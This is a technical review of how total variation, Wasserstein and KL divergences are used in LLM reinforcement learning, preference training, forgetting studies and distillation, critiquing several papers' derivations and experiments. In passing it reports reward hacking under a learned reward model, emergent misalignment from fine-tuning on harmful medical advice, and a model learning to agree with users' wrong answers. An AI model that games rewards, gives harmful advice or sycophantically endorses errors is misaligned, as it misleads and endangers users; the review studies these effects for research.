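Total variation (TV) and Wasserstein distances depend on how much probability moves, not on probability ratios. Researchers have used these distances to penalize drift from the reference policy and to limit the size of each training update, and have used TV to reinterpret methods that learn from human preferences.

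### A penalty based on word similarity

Suppose a model describing a picture of a small cat says "cat" 90% of the time and "kitten" and "table" 5% of the time each. Training then moves ten percentage points from "cat" to one of the other words. Any given f-divergence between the old and new distributions has the same value whichever word gains, although "kitten" is a good answer and "table" is not. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to motivate Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), which replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions.

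The cost C_ij is the Euclidean distance between the reference policy's embeddings of tokens i and j, which are the vectors the model uses to represent them. The costs stay fixed during training. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the cost matrix has 10 billion entries, and computing the exact Wasserstein distance would require solving a huge optimization problem at every position of every answer.

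Na and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn approximation, which adds a small incentive to spread the moves over many pairs of tokens:

W_λ(Q, P) = min [Σ γ_ij C_ij − H(γ)/λ]

As before, γ is the plan for moving probability, and H is its entropy. The approximation approaches the Wasserstein distance as λ grows, and WPR sets λ to 100. The best plan has the form

γ_ij = u_i exp(−λC_ij) v_j

so the program only has to find the vectors u and v. It alternately rescales u until the rows of γ sum to Q and v until the columns sum to P.

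The same problem has a dual form, which searches over a number φ_i for each token under Q and ψ_j for each token under P:

max [Σ φ_i Q(i) + Σ ψ_j P(j) − (1/λ) Σ exp(λ(φ_i + ψ_j − C_ij))]

At the solution, φ_i = (1/λ) ln u_i, which measures how quickly the distance grows as Q gives token i more probability. Subtracting βφ_i from the reward whenever the model samples token i therefore gives the correct gradient. The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its derivation and would turn the penalty into a bonus. The code probably has the right sign, because the measured penalties rise with the KL penalties (correlation 0.917).

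Without the smoothing, the penalties of two tokens cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Suppose "cat" is 0.2 from "kitten" and 1 from "table". If probability moves from "cat" to "kitten", the penalty for "kitten" is 0.2 higher than the penalty for "cat". If it moves to "table" instead, the difference is 1. With reverse KL, the difference is 1.22 in both cases. Moving more probability the same way increases the KL difference but not the Wasserstein difference. WPR therefore probably shares TV's weakness against rare answers with extreme rewards.

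To save computation, the program stores only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, it tracks the 128 most likely tokens under each policy plus the sampled one, and groups the rest together. A training step then takes only 2.5% longer than with KL.

### Comparison with KL and other f-divergences

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarize posts from TL;DR and to answer prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They had GPT-4o compare the answers on 50 prompts and repeated this five times. The table gives win rates in per cent against the model before reinforcement learning ("start") and against the model trained with reverse KL.

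| Penalty | Summaries, vs start | Summaries, vs reverse KL | Dialogue, vs start | Dialogue, vs reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

WPR's advantage over reverse KL was smaller with other models. With Gemma-7B, it won 53.2% of summary comparisons, and with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, it won 56.0% of dialogue comparisons. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% of programming problems on the first attempt with WPR and 8.32% with reverse KL.

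The comparison with reverse KL is sound, but the other baselines have a gradient problem like the one with K3 in the reward. The program subtracts βf(z)/z from the reward, where z = Q(x)/P(x). The average of f(z)/z under Q is the right divergence, but the penalty that gives the right gradient is f′(z). For reverse KL, the two differ only by a constant, which has no effect, but for the other baselines the difference changes the gradient.

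In the earlier two-token example, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the correct gradient is 0.400 for forward KL and 0.090 for TV. The baselines' formula gives −0.754 and −0.160, so both penalties push the model away from the reference policy. Na and colleagues attribute the poor summaries under forward KL and TV to exploding probability ratios, but the reversed gradient explains them at least as well. Forward KL did better on dialogue, where its weight was 0.0001, the lowest value tried.

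### Whether the embeddings matter

The paper's only test of the costs replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance between the same embeddings. The win rate on summaries against reverse KL was 64.4%, compared with 60.8%, a difference within the reported errors. The result therefore does not depend much on the distance formula, but the paper did not test whether it depends on the embeddings.

A stronger test would shuffle the costs so that they no longer matched the tokens' meanings. Another would make all costs equal, which turns the Wasserstein distance into TV. The paper's TV baseline can't serve as this control because its gradient is wrong. WPR's gain could therefore come from a penalty that stops growing as the model drifts, rather than from how it treats synonyms.

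The number of rescaling steps affected the win rate more than the distance formula did. With 5 steps instead of 10, the win rate fell to 32.8%. It also fell with 30 steps, to 53.6%, although more steps should bring the result closer to the true optimum. If the gain came from accurate semantic distances, adding steps should not have reduced it.

Na and colleagues also compared the penalties with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On dialogue, lower Wasserstein penalties went with more similar answers (correlation 0.17), while KL penalties showed almost no relation (0.02). On summaries, the correlations were 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL. This is some evidence that the Wasserstein penalty captures meaning, but the relationship is weak.

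The choice of embeddings could matter for safety because words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "increase" and "decrease", tend to have similar embeddings. A Wasserstein penalty based on these embeddings might be small even for a dangerous reversal in medical advice.

### Ratio clipping on rare and common tokens

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, limits how far the model moves in each update. Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. With the usual limit of 0.2, PPO stops raising a token's probability once ρ exceeds 1.2 and stops lowering it once ρ falls below 0.8.

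Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the TV between the two versions is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from the old version. PPO's check on whether the whole distribution has moved too far therefore relies on a single sampled token, and the result depends heavily on how common that token was.

Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and another's from 0.90 to 0.99. The rare token's ratio is 2, which exceeds PPO's clipping limit of 1.2, so the incentive to raise its probability would have ended at 0.0012. The common token's ratio of 1.1 is within the limit, although its probability rose 90 times as much. Clipping never limits increases for a token that starts at 0.90, because 1.2 × 0.90 is more than 1.

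Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks an update if it would move a token's probability further from its old value and the divergence between the old and new models already exceeds a threshold. To save memory, the simplest variant groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, so TV equals the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A variant that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

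The table shows where each rule stops pushing a token's probability up or down, using two of the paper's thresholds. KL here is forward KL, averaged under the old version of the model.

| Limit | 0.001 can rise to | 0.001 can fall to | 0.90 can rise to | 0.90 can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.72 |
| TV up to 0.15 | 0.151 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| KL up to 0.05 | 0.054 | nearly 0 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

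Both divergences allow the rare token's probability to change far more, but they differ on the common token. Raising its probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a TV of 0.09, which is within the TV limit, and a KL of 0.144, which is almost three times the KL limit. KL is larger because the remaining tokens lose nine tenths of their combined probability.

### Results with TV and KL limits

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five configurations. DPPO improved faster than GRPO and reached higher final scores in all five, and GRPO's training collapsed in one.

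They attribute this to looser limits on rare tokens and tighter limits on common ones, but their settings support only the first explanation. In four of the five configurations, the TV threshold was 0.2, and GRPO allowed ratios from 0.8 to 1.27. Under GRPO, a token's probability can therefore never fall by more than 0.2, so the TV limit is no stricter on decreases. It is stricter on increases only for tokens whose probability starts between about 0.74 and 0.80. The TV version's improvement over GRPO must therefore come mostly from looser limits on rare tokens.

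A separate experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base supports this. Removing the ratio limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training noticeably faster. Removing just the upper limit helped little, and removing just the lower one made early learning fast, but entropy then collapsed. The most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols, and words that help organize reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Since".

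Training still needs some limit. In a test on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, training without one eventually collapsed. To prevent this, it was enough to block updates from below-average answers where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. Ratio clipping would block these updates too, since such a fall means a ratio of at most 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence for having a limit than for choosing TV over ratios.

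Limiting each update does not prevent reward hacking. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a higher reward than GRPO (51.3 versus 36.7) and a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers (80.9% versus 77.1%). By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.3, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval.

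Other papers change the form of the limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for using the same threshold at every position in an answer. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds that clipping mostly affects rare tokens, but constrains the variance of ρ instead. This variance under the old policy equals the chi-squared divergence, so the method remains sensitive to large relative changes in rare tokens.

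Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's abrupt cutoff with a gradual one. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the usual update by a weight w. When the update pushes a token further from its old probability,

w = 1 − |Q_new(x) − Q_old(x)|/δ

The update shrinks as the shift approaches δ, and beyond δ it reverses and pulls the token back. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six training settings. Penalties based on forward KL and TV did worse. The TV penalty's weight takes one value when a token moves away and another when it moves back, regardless of how far the token has moved. Yao and colleagues conclude that the form of the gradient matters more than the name of the divergence.

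The paper gives δ as 12.5, although a probability cannot shift by more than 1. With that value, w would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and no update would reverse. Either 12.5 is some other kind of coefficient, or the improvement did not come from the corrective pull the paper describes.

### Preference methods as estimates of a distance

In Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the distance is between preferred and rejected responses, and not between two versions of a model. The argument starts from another way to write an f-divergence. If D⁺ is the distribution of preferred responses and D⁻ that of rejected ones,

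D_f(D⁺‖D⁻) = max over T of [average of T(y) under D⁺ − average of f*(T(y)) under D⁻]

T scores responses, and f* is the convex conjugate of f, meaning that f*(t) is the largest value of ty − f(y) over all y. Training sets T to a function of β ln[Q(y)/P(y)], the implicit reward in DPO, and minimizes the negative of the expression in brackets. With a flexible enough model, the lowest possible loss is minus the divergence.

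In slides for the paper, Haldar and colleagues match existing losses to distances. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) corresponds to TV, and binary classifier optimization (BCO) corresponds to Jensen-Shannon (JS). Both methods learn from responses labelled individually as good or bad. DPO corresponds to its own divergence. Haldar and colleagues also derive a new method, KLDO, from KL. The training data fix the distance between D⁺ and D⁻, and the model learns to estimate it. None of these distances acts as a penalty or a limit.

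To measure the effect on safety, Haldar and colleagues examined how a model represents prompts internally. After alignment, safe and harmful prompts formed more clearly separated groups, and models with greater separation resisted attacks better. Training on pairs of compliant answers and refusals separated the groups more than training on ordinary preference data, and improved safety. The results therefore depended on both the data and the loss.

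The choice of distance also changes the shape of the loss. Under KL, the score is the implicit reward, so the loss pushes every preferred response upwards equally hard. Under TV, the score is half the logistic function of the implicit reward, which levels off. For a preferred response with an implicit reward of 5, the push under TV is about 0.3% of the push under KL. Separating the effect of the distance from the effect of the loss shape requires comparing different losses for the same distance.

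Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *f-GRPO & Beyond* by training two Qwen2.5 models on one dataset of refusals and compliant answers. Their robustness score averages prompt separation, resistance to two sets of attacks and accuracy at recognizing toxic text. "New" marks losses derived directly from the formula above.

| Distance | Loss | Robustness, 7B | Robustness, 1.5B |
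|---|---|---|---|
| TV | KTO | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| TV | New | 69.3 | 57.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | BCO | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | New | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| KL, averaged under preferred responses | New | 53.7 | 47.3 |
| KL, averaged under rejected responses | New | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Chi-squared | New | 84.0 | 60.9 |

The two TV losses differ by at least 20 points at both sizes, while the new TV and JS losses differ by less than 12. The distance therefore can't explain KTO's low score. The two directions of KL differ by 27 and 33 points, but their losses also have different shapes, so we can't attribute even this gap to the distance alone.

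The same paper extends the approach to reinforcement learning with f-GRPO, which treats answers with above-average rewards as preferred and those with below-average rewards as rejected. The researchers trained two model sizes on three mathematics datasets and ranked the methods by accuracy. The versions using JS and Hellinger, another f-divergence, ranked above GRPO in all six cases. The TV version ranked below GRPO in two, and no version ranked first in all six.

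For safety training, f-GRPO relied on a learned reward model, and the 7B model's robustness score ranged from 30.7 with total variation (TV) to 65.8 with chi-squared. Adding the preference data to the training loss raised the TV version's score to 81.1, a gain larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores across divergences. The success rate of one set of attacks on the TV version fell from 56% to 3%.

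## Which measure of change predicts forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The lost abilities can include refusing harmful requests. If the distance between the model before and after fine-tuning predicted how much it forgets, developers could estimate the damage without retesting all its earlier abilities. They would use the divergence only to measure the change and wouldn't need it during training.

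### Measuring on old tasks or on the new one

The obvious place to measure the change is on the old tasks. Suppose the original model's predictions P on an old task match the true distribution of answers, and let Q be the fine-tuned model's predictions. The original model's average loss is −Σ P(x) ln P(x), and the fine-tuned model's is −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), so the increase in loss equals the forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q). *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) states this result for any old task on which training has converged.

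Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change on the new task instead, because a large model has too many old tasks to list. They propose that the forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the new task's prompts, predicts how much the model forgets, and they call this an "empirical forgetting law". Developers already have these prompts, so they can track this KL during training.

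The law came from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or the reinforcement learning method GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less.

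### Candidate measures on a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues needed training runs that took little compute so they could compare many possible predictors. They built a task called ParityMNIST, in which a network is given a handwritten digit and any digit of the same parity counts as correct. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had three layers and ten outputs. They first trained it on 500 examples each of ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on FashionMNIST.

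They used five training methods, with about 500 runs of each, counting checkpoints saved partway through. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. Its reported uncertainties are 0.01 to 0.02.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
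| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicts forgetting better than reverse KL by only 0.03, and TV predicts it much less well than either. The comparison left out JS, chi-squared and Wasserstein distances. It also covers only this small network, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so forward KL's advantage over reverse KL may not hold for language models.

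Part of the gap between the measures may come from how they behave late in training. Suppose the original network gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2, and SFT then teaches it to answer every even digit with 0. When the probabilities of the other four labels have fallen to 0.001 each, forward KL is 3.92, reverse KL is 1.58 and TV is 0.796. When they have fallen to 0.00001 each, forward KL is 7.60, but reverse KL is only 1.61 and TV is 0.800. If the network keeps forgetting between these two points, only forward KL changes enough to track it.

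Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the law by intervention. They computed an "oracle" distribution of labels, the one closest to the original network among all those with perfect accuracy, and used it for SFT. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close to the original network matters, but it doesn't favour one measure of closeness over another. The paper defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite for every perfectly accurate distribution if the original network ever errs. But as accuracy approaches 100%, the distribution with the lowest forward KL approaches the original one restricted to correct labels and rescaled, which also minimizes reverse KL and TV among perfectly accurate distributions.

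For the language models, the paper reports a fit only for KL, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates, noting that the errors average to zero. But errors average to zero in any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so a zero average doesn't show that the errors are noise.

They also leave open why a change on the new task should damage old abilities. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that this can happen in a simple linear classifier even when every training answer is correct. Suppose "4" and "four" are equally good answers, but the teacher gives "four" more often. SFT raises the score of "four", and because the tasks share weights, the score can also rise on old inputs where "four" is wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers equally does not make the model favor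 either if it started with no preference. The proof assumes exact average gradients, and its lower bound on forgetting applies only to a limited period of training.

### On-policy data or the direction of KL

Reinforcement learning's advantage looks surprising if we go by the usual labels, since mass-covering forward KL should preserve old behaviour better than mode-seeking reverse KL. SFT minimizes forward KL from the distribution that supplies the answers, while reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to the RLHF target. Both divergences measure distance to a training target, whereas the forgetting law uses distance from the original model.

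*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, SFT raised its MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues fitted Gaussian curves to a target with an old peak and a new one. When the model was a single curve, forward KL led to slightly less forgetting. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new peak, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL and stayed largely intact under reverse KL. They consider the two-peaked model closer to a real language model.

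However, the exercise does not isolate the effect of KL direction. The forward KL runs sampled data only from the new peak, so a model that fit the data perfectly would have lost the old one. The main text describes the new peak as the target for reverse KL too, but the appendix gives a target containing both peaks. If the appendix is right, only the reverse KL runs had a target that included the old peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) likewise proves that reverse KL preserves an old peak when the target includes it. At the optimum, the model equals the target, so every other divergence between them is also zero.

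The language model experiments point to on-policy data as the cause of reduced forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers, also led to little forgetting. Chen and colleagues then kept the SFT loss but had the current model write new training answers at the start of each epoch. This greatly reduced forgetting, while training only on answers from the original model did not. The source of the training text therefore affects forgetting even when the loss has the same form, a distinction that comes up again in distillation.

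Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four training methods on chemistry questions. Models trained with the two on-policy methods forgot less and moved less in KL, whether or not the training included wrong answers.

### Tests of the forgetting law

Chen and colleagues measured the same forward KL in their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Within each task, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but this pattern did not hold in other comparisons. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a KL of 61.1 after SFT on instruction following and lost 26.2 points on other tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, it had a higher KL of 70.6 but lost nothing. A KL threshold chosen on one task may therefore be useless on another.

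The law predicted forgetting even less well when models learned facts from documents. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained models on synthetic news or biomedical texts and correlated KL on the training domain with losses in instruction following and mathematics. For two models, the four correlations after news training ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. After biomedical training, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55, but this training generally caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so even 0.8 could arise by chance. The results therefore don't confirm the law, but they don't establish the opposite either.

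Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is a good proxy only when the new and old tasks are similar. For an old task whose rewards span a range B, they prove

change in average reward ≤ B √(H × K/2)

where H is the maximum answer length and K is the average forward KL per token on the old task, over text from the old model. The bound combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule, and it is loose for long answers. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires K to be no more than 0.00002 nats.

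Their experiments trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's average accuracy fell from 59.3% immediately after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task, it fell from 58.7% to 52.2%, so the penalty reduced forgetting at this size. Luo and colleagues report that the gain in final accuracy was not consistent across the three model sizes. SFT's accuracy fell much further, from 62.8% to 40.3%, so their results agree with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning forgets less, despite the paper's title.

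KL may still work as a rough warning sign. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examined 48 fine-tuning settings and found that most ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the base model, and that helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. Such a threshold is much weaker than a law that ranks models by how much they have forgotten, but other papers already rely on that law. *GFT* (2026) uses KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law in a proof.

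### The cost of penalizing the whole policy

If distance from the original model goes with forgetting, a natural response is to penalize that distance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy also limits how often the model can be right. Let p and q be the total probabilities of a correct answer under the reference policy P and the trained model Q. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the reference policy's distributions over correct and incorrect answers alone, and define Q⁺ and Q⁻ in the same way. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

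KL(P‖Q) = [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + p KL(P⁺‖Q⁺) + (1 − p) KL(P⁻‖Q⁻)

The bracket penalizes any change in the success rate, including the improvement that training is meant to produce. The last term ties the model to the reference policy's mistakes. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for incorrect ones and a penalty weight β, the optimal success rates are:

Forward KL: q = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)]

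Reverse KL: q = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−1/β)]

Both optima are below 1 whenever p is. A weak penalty lowers the optimum very little under reverse KL and somewhat more under forward KL, as in the earlier examples with β = 0.1. A strong penalty lowers it substantially under both. If p is 0.2 and β is 1, the optimum is 44.7% under forward KL and 40.5% under reverse KL.

The proposed alternative, Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), keeps only KL(P⁺‖Q⁺). It preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers and lets the success rate rise to 1. DPH-RL instead penalizes KL(P⁺‖Q) by replaying stored correct answers. This penalty has an additional −ln q term, so it also rewards a higher success rate on the replayed prompts.

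In the experiments, three Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics and then on chat. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept everything it had learned, and 0 means it did as badly as GRPO without a penalty. For chat, 100 is the score of GRPO without a penalty, and 0 is the score before chat training.

| Penalty | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
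|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers | 48 | 87 | 5 | 102 | 4 | 89 |
| Forward KL, correct answers | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability than reverse KL in every pairing. But it did so by replaying answers from the earlier model, so the source of the text may again explain part of the difference. The scale also exaggerates differences where GRPO without a penalty lost little, which may be why one score is −340.

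CoKL's advantage over forward KL on all answers is at most about 2 points in mathematics and between 2 and 8 points in chat. The proof doesn't directly explain this gain, because it assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, while the experiments applied the penalty to a separate set.

### Keeping a model aligned during narrow fine-tuning

Alignment is one of the things a model can forget. Training on a narrow set of harmful answers can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, a forum post, compared seven ways of preventing such spillover with a small set of aligned examples:

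- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations of the examples
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient from the examples
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, which restrict weight updates to chosen subspaces

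In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wanted a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved well elsewhere, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in only one context. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best trade-offs between the medical task and general alignment. Mixing the examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them extra weight improved it only at the expense of the medical task. One likely reason is that mixing trains the model to reproduce the wording of a few examples, while the KL penalty preserves the original model's whole distribution over next tokens.

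The second experiment trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users who proposed an answer were always right, so the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The aligned examples corrected users' mistakes about capital cities. The KL and representation penalties both looked promising, but gradient projection had the best trade-off. The error bars were wide with six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

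*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data itself. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also blocked the narrow behaviour and hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. The paper's best method mixed in ordinary instruction data, selecting answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Neither study compared KL with another divergence, but they suggest that the choice of prompts for the penalty matters a great deal.

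However, a penalty on aligned examples has limited scope. When Azarbal and colleagues varied the topic of the examples in the divisor experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems.

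## Forward and reverse KL in distillation

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a training text, which shows only one token per position. The distillation loss for a text is the sum, over all positions, of a divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions. A developer has to choose both the divergence and the model that writes the texts.

### Two changes at once

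Early work used forward KL on text from the teacher or a dataset. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods increasingly favour reverse KL because it has given better results. Two papers released in 2023 helped start this shift.

*MiniLLM* (2023) minimizes reverse KL on text that the student writes. It argues that forward KL makes a small student put probability on text the teacher would almost never write, which in practice is low-quality. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on what the teacher does most often. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which lets users choose both the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. In a test on school mathematics problems, training on the student's own text worked better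 than ordinary supervised distillation, probably because a student trained only on the teacher's text never learns what to do after its own mistakes.

Moving from forward KL on the teacher's text to reverse KL on the student's text changes both choices at once. The pairing follows from the chain rule for whole texts, but a token-level loss can use any of the four combinations. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, match each one to an established training method:

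| Divergence | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Supervised fine-tuning | DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into |
| Reverse KL | Offline reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |

The gradient of reverse KL is like a reinforcement learning gradient with a reward of ln[P(x)/Q(x)] for each token x that the student might produce.

Students trained by on-policy distillation often give less varied answers than their teachers. Either the divergence or the source of the text could cause this. Zucchet and Linderman studied the student's entropy to try to separate the two effects.

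### Why forward KL raises entropy

The main result is an exact formula for the student's entropy at a forward KL optimum. The student's probability for token x is Q(x) = exp(z(x))/Z, where z(x) is the token's logit and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying every logit by 1 + ε, for a small positive ε, makes the student slightly more confident everywhere. At an optimum, no small change to the parameters, including this one, affects the average loss to first order.

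Forward KL equals the cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), minus the teacher's entropy, which training cannot change. With the multiplied logits, the cross-entropy in one context is

−(1 + ε) Σ P(x) z(x) + ln Σ exp((1 + ε) z(x))

and its derivative at ε = 0 is

Σ Q(x) z(x) − Σ P(x) z(x)

At the optimum, this difference averages to zero over contexts. Since ln Q(x) = z(x) − ln Z, and ln Z is the same for every token, z(x) can be replaced by ln Q(x) in both sums. On average over contexts, then,

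−Σ Q(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

The left side is the student's entropy, H(Q). The right side is the cross-entropy, which equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Therefore

H(Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where each term is an average over contexts. KL is never negative, so the student's average entropy is at least as high as the teacher's, and the excess is exactly the divergence that training failed to remove. The two models don't have to be close for this to hold. Nor does it matter who wrote the text, as long as the set of contexts stays fixed. In a single context, however, the student's entropy can still be lower than the teacher's.

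For example, suppose the student can't distinguish between two equally common contexts, so it has to give the same probabilities in both. The teacher gives three tokens the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) in one context and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) in the other, so its entropy is 0.742 nats in each. The student that minimizes forward KL averages the two distributions and gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The remaining forward KL is 0.298 nats. The student's entropy is 1.040 nats, which is the teacher's entropy plus the remaining forward KL.

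### When reverse KL lowers entropy

In the same example, the best student under reverse KL gives probabilities proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities in the two contexts, about (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). Its entropy is 0.677 nats, below the teacher's. Reverse KL favors the first token because the teacher often produces it in both contexts. The second and third tokens each have a probability of only 1% in one of the contexts, and reverse KL heavily penalizes a student that produces them there.

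Reverse KL can be split into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = −Σ Q(x) ln P(x) − H(Q)

The first part is large when the student produces tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, which usually pushes the student towards a few safe tokens. The second part rewards entropy. When the teacher spreads its probability more evenly, few tokens are very unlikely, so the first part varies less and the second can outweigh it. For example, if we change the teacher's probabilities to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), the best student under reverse KL is about (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). Its entropy is 0.995 nats, compared with 0.943 for the teacher.

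Zucchet and Linderman saw the same reversal in their small network with 64 tokens. Reverse KL lowered entropy at first, then raised it once the teacher was too diffuse or there were too many contexts for the student to fit. They also prove that for a nearly uniform teacher, both directions of KL have approximately the same optimum, with an average entropy gap of

H(Q) − H(P) ≈ (1 − h/n)(ln d − H(P))

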